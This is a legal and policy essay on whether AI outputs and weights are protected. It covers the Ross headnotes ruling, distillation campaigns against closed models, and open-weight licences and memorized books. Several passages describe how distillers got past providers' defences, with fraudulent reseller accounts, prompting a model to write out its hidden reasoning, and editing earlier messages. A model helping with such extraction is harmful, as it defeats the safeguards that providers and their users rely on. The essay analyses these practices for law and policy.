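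The merger objection has some force. A headnote must state one rule accurately, in about the length of a short paragraph and in language close to the court's. Two competent editors could easily write nearly the same sentence, and a copyright in that sentence comes close to a copyright in the rule. The best answer is that Bibas chose only headnotes that clearly differed from the opinion, so each of the 2,243 made a point that could be expressed in at least one other way, the judge's own. But merger also covers ideas that can be expressed in only a few ways, and one alternative does not prove that there are many. The result seems right for a headnote that includes the facts of a case, but doubtful for one that states only a rule.

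#### Was the copying fair?

Ross's main fair use argument was that its customers never saw the headnotes. Ross used them only in training, and its product returned public court opinions. The judges accepted that this intermediate step "arguably" made the use slightly different. But Westlaw used the headnotes to help people find relevant law, and Ross used them to build a tool for the same purpose, so the judges called its use "minimally transformative" at best.

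Ross relied on *Sega*, *Connectix* and *Google v. Oracle*. The court distinguished these cases because the copying in them was necessary, writing that "[u]nlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying." Sega's rivals had to copy object code to reach the unprotected functions inside it. Ross already had ten million free opinions from which to write its questions, but used headnotes because they were easier.

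The necessity test fits *Sega* and *Connectix* well and *Oracle* less well, because Google could have designed its own commands for Android and asked programmers to learn them. Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, made this point about the trial ruling, noting that other smartphones had worked without being easy for Java programmers to write for. He also criticized Bibas for passing over decisions on plagiarism detectors and library scanning, where courts allowed copying by machines that never showed readers the text as a substitute for the original. The Third Circuit did address Google's book scanning, reasoning that Google's search tool had a different purpose from reading and could lead people to buy the books, while Ross wanted to replace Westlaw.

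On the other factors, the court found that the factual nature of the headnotes slightly favored Ross. Ross argued that it had taken only 0.08 percent of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. That is about 22,000, so the figure must include many more than the 2,243 in the ruling (about 0.008 percent). The percentage did not matter to the judges, who treated each headnote as a complete work and thought that Ross had needed none of them.

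Market harm also counted against Ross, which had advertised its service as a rival to Westlaw and won over some law firms. Nobody sells headnotes separately, but according to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, the judges at the June 2026 hearing raised an earlier case about film trailers. Disney had no market for trailers alone either, but it used them to attract visitors to its own site, so a website that took them made Disney's site less valuable.

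The court noted in a footnote that Ross had tried to get into Westlaw with a law firm's credentials and that one employee had posed as a solo practitioner. The judges thought this hurt Ross, to whatever extent good faith still matters to fair use. Courts would likely take the same view of companies that open accounts under false names to query a rival's model.

### What the ruling would mean for a distiller

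Supporters of the decision expect it to reach well beyond legal search, as in Madigan's (2026) *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, written for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners. During the appeal, supporters of Thomson Reuters had argued that a copy made during development is not automatically lawful because the final product contains none of it. That is correct even under *Sega*, where the court excused such copies only as fair use. But the judges said that Ross's system was not generative, and that this was "no more than an ordinary copyright case." Copyright lawyers expect litigants to test the reasoning in the pending generative AI suits almost at once, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

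Thomson Reuters v. Ross matters to a distiller only if someone owns the copyright in the teacher's answers. Thomson Reuters won because people had written the headnotes. If a language model had written them, with no creative contribution from the company's editors, Ross could have copied all 28 million without infringing US copyright, no matter how directly the two companies competed or how much the model had cost.

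But if a court held that a provider owned its model's answers, and a rival had trained a chatbot on a million of them, much of the Third Circuit's reasoning would favor the provider. Both products serve the same purpose, answering questions for the public. Each answer would be a complete work. The student competes with the teacher, often at a lower price. A distiller who wanted general ability could have trained on public text or paid people to write examples, although that would have been slower and more expensive.

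The distiller's best reply would be that, unlike Ross, it had no other source for what it needed. The behaviour of a closed-weight model is function, which copyright does not protect, and an outsider can study it only by collecting the model's answers. Accolade was in a similar position with Sega's cartridges, and *Connectix* allowed the copying even though the finished product competed with the original. The reply is good for a distiller who needs to reproduce something particular to the teacher, for example so that customers can switch without rewriting their prompts. It is weaker for one who only wants a capable model cheaply, and it fails if the student reproduces the teacher's answers at length, because the finished products in the software cases contained little or none of the copied code.

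## What can stop distillation if copyright does not?

Throughout 2026, American AI companies accused Chinese rivals of training on their models' answers. They complained to Congress, closed accounts and changed how their models respond, but none appears to have sued, partly because every lawsuit open to them has a weakness.

### What the companies alleged

In a February 12 memo to the House Select Committee on China, OpenAI accused DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of the R1 model, of trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories and of disguising its requests to get past OpenAI's defences, according to the Taipei Times (2026). Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, told the committee in April that Google, Anthropic and xAI had made similar accusations.

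*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to run more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's Claude models.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic thinks the company wanted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grades for other answers, and uncontroversial replies to politically sensitive questions |
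| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, control of a computer, and vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies used resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of ordinary customers. Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses and request data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

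Anthropic later accused Alibaba of a larger campaign involving 25,000 accounts and 28.8 million interactions over six weeks, according to *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (Johnson, 2026). In July Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights, but he did not explain how the government knew.

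In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), that added StepFun and Z.AI (also called Zhipu) to the list of accused companies. It described distillation as the core of Chinese companies' AI development rather than a supplement to it.

### How much did it help?

Moonshot did not answer CyberScoop's request for comment on Kimi K3. The Chinese government warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026). In 2025, DeepSeek denied to reviewers for *Nature* that R1 had learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models, but conceded that the web pages in its training data probably included text written by AI. One reviewer, Lewis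 Tunstall of Hugging Face, could not rule out copying, but thought other laboratories' attempts to reproduce the method suggested that DeepSeek had not needed to copy.

The dates in the agencies' account of DeepSeek conflict. They write that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and another model, V3. But the twelve include GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. R1 came out in January 2025, before most of the twelve existed. DeepSeek later updated both models, so the agencies may have meant the newer versions, but the list cannot explain the original R1's performance.

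The number of exchanges is a poor guide to their value in training. If an exchange averages 1,000 tokens, Anthropic's 16 million exchanges come to 16 billion tokens, about a thousandth of what Meta used to train Llama 3.1. A model cannot get most of its knowledge of language and facts from so little text. Developers use such answers in the later stages of training, where a small amount of well-chosen material can greatly change a model's behaviour.

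The published measurements come mainly from the companies making the accusations. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article by 许 on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, reports Anthropic's finding that students trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, while students trained on summaries of that reasoning scored 71.8 percent. The gap shows how much more the full reasoning helped than the summaries did, but measuring the total effect of distillation would also require the score of the same student trained without any of Claude's text.

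### What governments had done by December 2026

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), a bill introduced in April, would make some distillation grounds for sanctions. It defines a "model extraction attack" as unauthorized extraction of a closed model's capabilities to train or improve another model. The querying must also get around access controls, use false credentials, or break terms that specifically forbid such training. Officials could infer the purpose of the queries from their volume, pattern and timing.

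The State Department would publish a list of attackers, and the president could freeze their American assets. The Commerce Department and other agencies would decide whether to add the attackers to the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may supply to listed foreign organizations.

The bill protects only American-owned models and penalizes only foreigners. As introduced, it counted any foreign person who carries out an extraction attack as an "entity of concern", not just those from China and Russia. A Canadian start-up that trained on Claude's answers in violation of Anthropic's terms would fit the definition.

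The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026 by 43 votes to none, according to The Lobby's page on the bill. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* dates the vote to April 22 and a White House memorandum, NSTM-4, to the next day. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that Kratsios warned in the memorandum that foreign companies could match American products on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost.

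The bill does not seem to have become law. In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass it. In October a bipartisan group proposed a milder bill, under which the federal standards agency NIST would help develop guidance on distillation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). The government had not put any company on the Entity List over distillation by mid-October (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). Zhipu was already on it for other reasons.

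On November 20, two House committees released the results of a joint investigation, concluding that much of China's apparent AI progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models (House Select Committee on China, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models*, 2026). The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which published the findings, also reported that American firms help supply the data that trains Chinese models.

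### Terms of service

Most providers forbid customers to use a model's answers to develop a competing model. An engineer who opens an account under her company's name accepts that rule, and breaking it is an ordinary breach of contract. But if her company buys access through a reseller, the reseller accepts the terms and she may never see them. If she buys a collection of other people's conversations with the model, she has promised the provider nothing. Martindale describes such purchases as harder to stop than direct attacks.

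Even if a provider proves a clear breach of its terms, it may recover little in court. It has to prove its loss, and the distiller paid for the answers. The provider would have to show how many customers left for the student model because of what that model learned from the provider's answers.

The best precedent for a provider is the award SAS won in the United States against World Programming for breaching its software licence. But in 2018 an English judge refused to enforce the award in Britain, partly because the licence's restrictions on studying the program were void under English law. A provider that won against a company in Beijing could face similar trouble collecting.

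Closing the account needs no judge, so providers rely on that. Anthropic found that resellers simply replaced each banned account with a new one.

### When copyright law overrides the contract

Section 301 of the Copyright Act displaces state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright. Contract law is state law, so a distiller can argue that a contractual ban on copying unprotected text is equivalent to copyright and therefore unenforceable. Courts disagree about when this argument succeeds.

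In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a company compiled telephone listings on a disc and sold it to consumers under a licence that barred commercial use. Matthew Zeidenberg bought the disc and put the listings online. After *Feist* the listings themselves were free to copy, but the Seventh Circuit enforced the licence, reasoning that a contract, unlike a copyright, binds only the people who make it. In *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003), the Federal Circuit enforced a licence that banned reverse engineering. The dissent argued that this cancelled a right Congress had provided.

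*Shadow Derivatives* contrasts these rulings with the Fifth Circuit's *Vault v. Quaid* (1988), but that case helps a distiller less than the contrast suggests. The court struck down a Louisiana statute that authorized software companies to ban disassembly in their licences, which made the ban in Vault's licence unenforceable. It did not hold that federal law overrides every contractual ban on disassembly.

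Two newer rulings are more useful to a distiller. Genius, a website that publishes song lyrics but does not own them, used a Morse code message hidden in the apostrophes of its transcriptions to catch Google displaying them. The Second Circuit held in 2022 that copyright law displaced Genius's contract claim, because the promise at issue was essentially a promise not to copy. The order does not bind later panels. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), Judge Alsup dismissed claims against a company that had collected public posts from the social network X. He thought X was trying to run a private copyright system over material that belonged to its users or to nobody.

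Section 301 may not help a distiller, because it covers only works of authorship. Courts have read that category to include unprotected parts of human works, such as facts, but text that no human wrote may fall outside it. If so, the lack of a human author would deny the provider a copyright but help it keep its contract claim. The distiller could still argue, as Alsup reasoned, that enforcing the ban would conflict with the purposes of copyright law.

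Contract terms about access should survive copyright preemption more easily than terms about training, because a promise to use one's real name, or not to use the service from a blocked country, has nothing to do with copying. Anthropic's complaint about fraudulent accounts is therefore stronger than a complaint only that someone trained on its answers.

### Trade secrets

A closed model's weights are a good example of a trade secret. The developer guards them, and they are valuable because competitors do not have them. Someone who steals the file, or takes it from an employer as Claude Arney took ADAPTER, can be liable no matter who wrote the numbers. The protection generally ends if the developer publishes the file.

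A trade secret claim against a distiller is difficult because the distiller never has the weights file, and the model's answers are not secret, since the provider sends them to anyone who pays. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act also expressly allows reverse engineering, which usually covers studying a product's outputs. But the Act treats misrepresentation as an improper way to get a secret, so a distiller's use of false accounts again helps the provider's case.

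*Compulife v. Newman* (2020) is the provider's most promising case. Compulife kept a secret database of life insurance premiums but let anyone request single quotes online. A competitor used a program to collect millions of them. The Eleventh Circuit held that taking so many quotes could be theft of the database, even though the public could see each one. A distiller likewise collects millions of answers that would be harmless one at a time. But unlike the quotes, which were entries in the secret database, Claude's answers are not pieces of its weights. The provider would therefore have to define its secret as the model's overall ability, and courts expect a more precise description.

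Hidden reasoning is a better candidate. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and providers often show customers only a summary. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, and that Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. A customer who tricks the model into printing the hidden text has obtained something the provider meant to keep secret, but a reconstruction is not that text.

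Trade secret law also requires the provider to have taken reasonable steps to protect the information. In OpenAI's own tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54.0 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 percent against GPT-6.2 Astra (O'Shei, 2026, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*). A defendant accused of distilling the earlier model would surely cite the 54.0 percent rate to argue that its protections were inadequate.

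### Hacking and circumvention statutes

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids access to a computer without authorization. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use. The Supreme Court held that he had not violated the act, because he had misused information he could access rather than entered a part of the system that was closed to him. A paying customer who breaks a rule against using a model's outputs to train competing models seems to be in a similar position.

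A company that returns after a ban is in a worse legal position. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that a company violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act when it kept accessing Facebook after receiving a letter telling it to stop, and switched internet addresses to avoid a block. The resellers did something similar when they opened replacement accounts. But a civil plaintiff recovers mainly the cost of investigating and repairing the intrusion, which is tiny compared with the value of a frontier model, and American prosecutors can rarely bring engineers in China to court.

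The Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans breaking digital locks, but only locks on copyrighted works. If neither a model's answers nor its weights are copyrighted, the ban doesn't cover a lock on them. The Federal Circuit similarly refused to apply the ban in *Chamberlain v. Skylink* (2004), a dispute over garage door openers, because customers used the lock's software without infringing any copyright.

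The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank, concludes that computer-access and trade secret law are probably not enough against coordinated, state-backed extraction. That seems right for the largest campaigns, mainly because each legal claim is slow, partial and hard to enforce abroad.

### Competition law

Chinese courts have used unfair competition law to protect a model, in Douyin's case against Yiruike. An American company such as Anthropic could try the same claim against a distiller in China, but it would be harder to win. Yiruike had copied the model's parameters and competed with Douyin for the same users. A distiller copies a model's answers, and Anthropic has no commercial service in China that could lose customers to it.

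In the United States, antitrust law is more likely to help the distiller. A contract term that bars every customer from building a competing model protects the seller from competition, and Henderson and Lemley expect judges to be more hostile to such terms than to bans on harmful uses. A start-up acting alone can usually impose a ban on competing models safely, but the risk is greater for a dominant company or for several leading companies that impose the same ban together.

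Cooperation against distillers needs some care for the same reason. Anthropic shares technical evidence of attacks with other AI companies, and the House committees recommend more sharing of threat information. Exchanging the addresses of fraudulent accounts should be lawful, but an agreement among the leading providers to refuse service to a named rival could amount to a group boycott.

### Defences that do not need a court

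Technical measures have so far done more than lawsuits. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates, from early evidence, that new methods have cut the data distillers harvest by 90 to 99 percent. According to 许, API accounts created after August 31 can no longer edit Claude's earlier messages, which distillers did to extract its reasoning. Anthropic also uses software to block suspicious requests, with a false alarm rate below 0.1 percent, and charges for the blocked requests. It has closed tens of thousands of accounts and says this cost it meaningful revenue.

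These measures have drawbacks for honest customers. O'Shei objects that people pay for the reasoning and need it to notice when an automated process goes wrong. The federal agencies recommend that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. This is more troubling, because a researcher whom the software flags by mistake would get worse answers without knowing it.

Distillers can also move to a provider with weaker defences, so one company's work does limited good unless others follow.

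### Should the law do more?

*Shadow Derivatives* argues that AI companies already have too much control because they use contracts to take back the learned abilities that copyright leaves unowned. Their terms define the customer's output narrowly, reserve everything else, claim all improvements and forbid training on the answers. The essay calls the result "contractual derivatives", because they work like intellectual property although no statute created them. It proposes that courts examine such terms more closely without voiding them all. A judge would ask whether the customer could see and value what it was giving up, and whether enforcement would recreate control that copyright law denies the provider.

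The argument about consent is strong for the essay's main example, a bank whose data improves a fraud detector that the vendor then sells to the bank's competitors. The bank cannot observe what the model learned from its data. The argument is weak for a laboratory that reads a ban on training and evades it through thousands of accounts, since the laboratory knows what it is taking. Only the essay's concern about copyright policy applies to both cases.

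Developers answer that if rivals can copy cheaply, nobody will be willing to pay for the original. The House committees describe a Zhipu model that, by an American developer's account, matched the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos Preview five months after Anthropic judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. If five months is the usual lead, a company has little time to earn back its training costs. Computer Associates gave a similar warning in *Altai*, and companies kept designing programs after the ruling. But training a frontier model costs far more than designing a scheduler, so the comparison is only modestly reassuring.

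Anthropic also argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. This concern applies to any capable model without safeguards, including one trained from scratch, which a ban on distillation would not cover. The ban would also prohibit distilled models that have good safeguards. Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislators define and forbid dangerous uses than leave the matter to each company's terms.

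Johnson notes that critics also accuse the companies of inconsistency, because they built their own models largely from other people's writing without asking or paying. Reddit, for example, sued Anthropic in 2025 for scraping its site in violation of its user agreement, and Anthropic moved the case to federal court by arguing that copyright law displaced Reddit's claims. If Anthropic sued a distiller for violating its terms, the distiller could make much the same argument.

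Anthropic replies that distillation is a legitimate method and that it objects to fraud, evasion of regional limits and covert extraction on a huge scale. Kratsios makes the same distinction. That distinction separates the fake accounts from ordinary web crawling, but not from the pirated books that Anthropic kept in *Bartz*. The companies can also argue, from the Third Circuit's reasoning against Ross, that a student model replaces its teacher while a chatbot does not usually replace a novel. That argument is much less convincing for news sites and reference works, whose readers can now get the same information from a chatbot.

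Legislators could write the distinction into the bill. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes a proposal to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction, instead of letting a breach of private terms suffice. Terms differ between companies and can change overnight, and a judge might refuse to enforce the terms on which a federal sanction rested. The narrower definition would still cover most of what Anthropic alleged in February, but it would not cover a company that trains on conversations other people chose to publish, as Vicuna's developers did.

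## What do the answers mean for releasing weights openly?

A company that publishes its weights can no longer cut off a user by closing an account or protect the weights as a trade secret, so it relies on the licence it posts with them. Most open licences are copyright licences, which have little legal force if nobody owns copyright in the weights. If the weights contain other people's books, publishing the weights may infringe copyright, and the developer's licence cannot fix that.

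### Enforcing a licence that costs nothing

Robert Jacobsen managed a group of volunteers who wrote DecoderPro, a free program for setting up the chips that control model trains. The Artistic License, a standard open-source licence, let anyone copy and change it. Matthew Katzer's company, which sold a competing program, used some of the files but left out the authors' names, the copyright notices and the description of changes that the licence required.

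The trial judge thought Katzer had at most broken a contract, and refused to order him to stop. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), the Federal Circuit set that decision aside because the licence allowed copying "provided that" the user met its terms, and those words normally create a condition in California contracts.

Google's online casebook on open-source law distinguishes conditions from covenants, which are promises to do or not do something. A licensee who breaks a covenant still has permission to copy, so the owner can sue only for breach of contract. If the licensee does not meet a condition, they have no permission and their copying infringes copyright.

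With free software, this difference often determines whether a lawsuit is worth filing. The owner loses no sales when a copier removes the authors' names, so contract damages may be close to zero. A copyright owner who registered the work in time can instead claim statutory damages of $750 to $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 for deliberate infringement. The owner can also sue people who never agreed to the licence.

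Owners cannot turn every licence rule into a condition. Blizzard, which makes the online game *World of Warcraft*, forbade players to use bots, and Michael Donnelly sold a bot called Glider that played the game for its users. Blizzard argued that players who ran Glider lost their licence and infringed whenever the game loaded into their computers' memory. The Ninth Circuit rejected this argument in *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), although Blizzard won other parts of the case. According to the law firm Proskauer's *Ninth Circuit Rules on License Conditions Versus Contract Covenants* (2011), breaking a licence term infringes copyright only if the term is closely connected to one of the owner's exclusive rights, such as copying or distribution, and a ban on cheating has no such connection. The judges treated payment as a special case, because a person who keeps using software without paying may well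 infringe.

### What remains if nobody owns the weights

Both cases involved a valid copyright, and Katzer never disputed Jacobsen's. Without a copyright, the distinction between conditions and covenants hardly matters, because people who need no permission to copy can ignore the conditions attached to that permission. Henderson and Lemley conclude that a traditional open-source licence is then "relatively meaningless".

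Share-alike licences would lose the most if copyright did not protect weights. The best known is the GNU General Public License, which covers the Linux operating system. Anyone who distributes a modified version must license it on the same terms or infringe the original authors' copyright. If a developer released unprotected weights on such terms, a rival could fine-tune them and sell the result under any terms. The rival would have no copyright in its own version either, so it would have a good reason to keep the new file private, which share-alike terms are meant to prevent.

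Most popular open-weight models have permissive licences, which require little more than that users keep the notices, so their developers would lose little if copyright did not cover weights. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) counts permissive licences on 61.4 percent of the top 500 models, including 223 under Apache 2.0 and 63 under the MIT License. These licences would still be useful, since they reassure users in case a court later decides that copyright does cover weights, and Apache 2.0 also grants permission under the contributors' patents.

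A developer that wants more than notices can try contract law, if federal copyright law doesn't displace the claim. In *Artifex v. Hancom* (2017), a federal judge in California let a software company sue for breach of the GNU licence as a contract, because the defendant had publicly stated that it used the software under that licence. But the developer has to show that the user agreed. Henderson and Lemley note that people must click to accept Meta's terms when they download Llama from its official page, but that others re-upload models with the terms changed or removed. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), the Second Circuit refused to enforce terms that appeared below the download button against people who had downloaded the program without scrolling down to them. A licence file in a folder of weights is not much easier to notice than those terms were.

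An older DeepSeek licence, which ScanCode LicenseDB reproduces, tried to solve this problem by requiring anyone who passed on the model to include the restrictions on its use in their own agreement with the next person. If one distributor leaves the restrictions out, that distributor has broken a contract, but the next person has promised nothing, and without a copyright DeepSeek would have no other claim against them. DeepSeek has since moved to the MIT License, under which it released an improved V3 model in March 2025 (SiliconANGLE, *DeepSeek releases improved V3 model under MIT license*, 2025).

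### Three licences compared

The MIT License on DeepSeek's R1 model lets anyone use, copy, modify and sell it, provided that all copies include the copyright and permission notices. Moonshot AI used the same text for Kimi K2 in 2025 but added a clause for large businesses, which it kept for K2.5. In July 2026 it dropped the MIT name and released K3 under stricter terms, which appear on the model's page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3*.

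| Licence | Main terms | If copyright covers the weights | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT (DeepSeek-R1) | Keep the copyright and permission notices | Distributing copies without the notices infringes, as in *Jacobsen* | Anyone may remove the notices |
| Modified MIT (Kimi K2.5) | Also display "Kimi K2.5" in products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue | Uncertain, since a label on a hosted product has little to do with copying | A contract claim against users who agreed |
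| Kimi K3 | The same display rule for "Kimi K3"; companies that sell access to models and take in more than $20 million over 12 months need a separate agreement | The rule for sellers probably holds, because it works like a price | A contract claim against users who agreed |

The revenue threshold in the K3 rule on selling access counts all revenue of a company and its affiliates, not just revenue from K3. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* calls the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. Companies that use K3 only internally are exempt.

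Moonshot can probably collect from these sellers whether or not it owns a copyright. The K3 file is 1.56 terabytes, so most people will use it through a company with the necessary hardware. Such companies are few, easy to identify and likely to want early access to the next model. When the weights came out, seven providers were already offering K3 on the marketplace OpenRouter, most at Moonshot's own prices (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). The matching prices may mean those providers had signed agreements.

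### How the Cursor dispute ended

The March 2026 dispute over Composer 2, which Cursor built on Kimi K2.5 without saying so, came closest to testing one of these licences. According to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*, a developer called Fynn routed the product's traffic through his own computer and found the Kimi model's identifier in a request. Cursor was then worth $29.3 billion, so its revenue was very probably above $20 million a month, the threshold above which the licence required it to display the name "Kimi K2.5" prominently.

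The dispute ended without a lawsuit. Moonshot's Kimi account congratulated Cursor and described its access through the hosting company Fireworks as "an authorized commercial partnership", in a post that Willison (2026) reproduced. An owner can grant permission on terms other than those of its public licence, so Cursor may never have been in breach. The K3 licence now explicitly exempts anyone who uses the model through Moonshot's own products or certified partners from both the display rule and the rule for sellers.

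No court had to decide whether Moonshot owned any rights in its weights, and similar disputes may also end without a ruling. The developer would rather have a paying partner than risk a ruling that its weights are free to copy, and the user would rather not risk losing in court. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes the enforceability of open-weight licences as often limited. That is fair as a statement about courts, but Cursor's embarrassment shows that customers and competitors also press companies to comply.

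### When every download copies a book

If a model contains a copy of a novel, each new copy of the model is also a new copy of the novel. Lemley and Cooper point out that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic may infringe through the copies on their own servers, but they do not distribute those copies. A developer that releases its weights does distribute copies, so it may face greater liability than a company that hosts an identical model.

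American damages rules reduce this difference. An author who chooses statutory damages gets one award per work from each defendant, however many copies that defendant made. The developer of a model that had memorized 1,000 registered books would therefore face between $750,000 and $150 million in damages, whether people downloaded the weights ten times or a million times. But an author can instead choose to recover actual losses and the infringer's profits, and might also be able to sue each downloader.

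Open release adds legal risk in other ways. Distribution is a separate exclusive right, which a hosted service does not infringe just by keeping the file. A hosting company can choose which countries its servers are in, but an open developer cannot stop people from making copies in Germany, where a court has treated a model as a reproduction of songs. An open developer also cannot rely on filters to argue that memorized text is out of reach, because anyone who downloads the weights can run them without those filters.

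Lemley and Cooper think this result makes little sense as policy, because being open does not in itself make a model more harmful. The practical harm to the novelist supports their view. Nobody needs to download a huge model to get a pirated copy of one book, and a popular chatbot that recites chapters could reach far more readers. A rule that penalizes distributing weights would also push developers to keep them private, making it harder for researchers to find out what models have memorized. Most of the strongest evidence about memorized books comes from open-weight models.

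One good reason remains to treat open release differently. If a hosted model recites a novel, the company can block the output the same day. An open developer can publish a corrected version but cannot withdraw the old one. This would justify asking open developers to take more care before release, such as testing whether the model recites well-known books, but not a larger penalty for the same memorization.

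### Hosts and downstream users

Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a website that hosts models uploaded by its users does not owe damages for infringing files if it did not know that they infringed and removes them promptly once the owner complains. The uploader can object, and the website may then restore the file unless the owner sues.

The notice-and-takedown system works badly for models. A complaint about one novel would take down an entire model, while the same text would remain in the hundreds of fine-tuned versions that other users had uploaded. The host would also have to judge a question of law that American courts have not settled, and a cautious host would remove the file and leave the uploader to dispute the removal.

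The EU's Digital Services Act has a similar rule for hosts. Morrison Foerster explains that the Munich court refused to apply it to Suno because the songs Suno's model generated were Suno's own information. A site that only stores models uploaded by its users has a much better claim to the exemption, but could lose it by ignoring a well-documented complaint.

People who download a model could be liable too, even if they do not know what it contains. An accountant who installs an open model to sort invoices may have copied a novel contained in its weights. Her purpose would give her a good fair use argument, and a court can reduce statutory damages to $200 per work for someone who had no reason to suspect infringement. Authors are unlikely to sue her when the developer has more money. But she bears the risk herself, because the MIT and Kimi K3 licences both exclude any warranty that the model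 does not infringe. Some hosted services promise to cover copyright claims against their business customers.

### Injunctions and destruction

The Munich court ordered Suno to stop infringing the six songs and held it liable for damages, in an amount still to be set. The judgment is not final. Such an order is harsher for a model than for most products because a developer has no simple way to remove one song from the weights. It may have to withdraw the model from Germany or replace it.

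American judges have more discretion over injunctions. When the Federal Circuit decided *Jacobsen*, courts in California presumed that copyright infringement caused irreparable harm, which made injunctions easier to get. The Federal Circuit noted that the presumption might not survive a 2006 Supreme Court decision on patents, and courts have since largely abandoned it. To get an injunction now, an author has to prove that money would not be enough.

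The Copyright Act also lets a judge order the destruction of infringing copies. In its suit against OpenAI and Microsoft, *The New York Times* has asked for the destruction of all GPT models and training sets that incorporate its work. Lemley and Cooper report that plaintiffs have made such requests in numerous cases, and they think there are good equitable reasons to refuse. A model that contains a few hundred articles also contains much that does not belong to the newspaper, and the loss to the defendant and its users from destroying it would far exceed the value of the articles. A narrower order is easier to justify. When Anthropic settled *Bartz*, it agreed to destroy its pirated book files and kept its models.

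An order to destroy the weights would accomplish very little against an open model, because it binds only the defendant and those acting together with it. Strangers who had already downloaded the weights could keep their copies unless the author sued them too.

### Why it is hard to take a book out

One possible compromise is to remove the book from the weights, which researchers call unlearning. Lemley and Cooper describe unlearning as very difficult and perhaps impossible to do completely.

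The cleanest method is to delete the book from the training data and retrain the model from scratch. Meta reported using about 7 million hours of time on GPUs, the chips that do the calculations, to train Llama 3.1 70B. That is about 800 years on a single chip. The new model could still learn much of the same text from long quotations and pirated copies elsewhere in the data.

Changing the existing weights is cheaper. A developer can train the model further to make the book's next words less probable, but the book isn't stored in a separate group of weights. The weights that help produce it also help with grammar, names and other stories, so this training can damage unrelated abilities. It is also hard to verify that the book is gone, because a model that seems to have lost it can produce it again after fine-tuning, as Liu and colleagues found with Llama 3.1 405B.

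Partial removal may still help in court. If judges ask whether a work is easy to extract, as Lemley and Cooper expect, a developer only needs to make extraction difficult. That defence is more reliable for a hosted model than for an open one, because the owner of a hosted model controls any further training. Anyone can fine-tune an open model, which could make the work easier to extract again.

A developer would also have to know which books to remove. Lemley and Cooper write that testing about 0.1 percent of the Books3 collection on Llama models took more than a year of GPU time. At that rate, testing the whole collection would take over a thousand years of GPU time, more than Meta spent training the 70-billion-weight model, and Books3 is only a small part of the training data. For the same reason, a developer cannot simply buy licences for whatever its model has memorized. Testing only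 the few hundred best-known books, which the model is most likely to have memorized, is much more realistic.

### One release, both questions

Suppose a tutoring company in Ohio fine-tunes Llama 3.1 70B on its own lessons, calls the result SchoolMate and publishes the full checkpoint under the MIT License. Its engineers have read that the base model can reproduce the first Harry Potter novel.

Meta's terms require the name of any model derived from Llama 3.1 to begin with "Llama", as Henderson and Lemley note, so the name SchoolMate breaks them. If Meta owns a copyright in the weights and a court treats the naming rule as a condition, the company has infringed. A school that downloads SchoolMate has infringed too, because the company could not pass on a permission it did not have. If nobody owns the weights, Meta can sue the company for breach of contract if the company clicked to accept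 the terms, but Meta would struggle to measure its financial loss from the missing name. The school would owe Meta nothing, and the company could not enforce its own MIT License over the weights.

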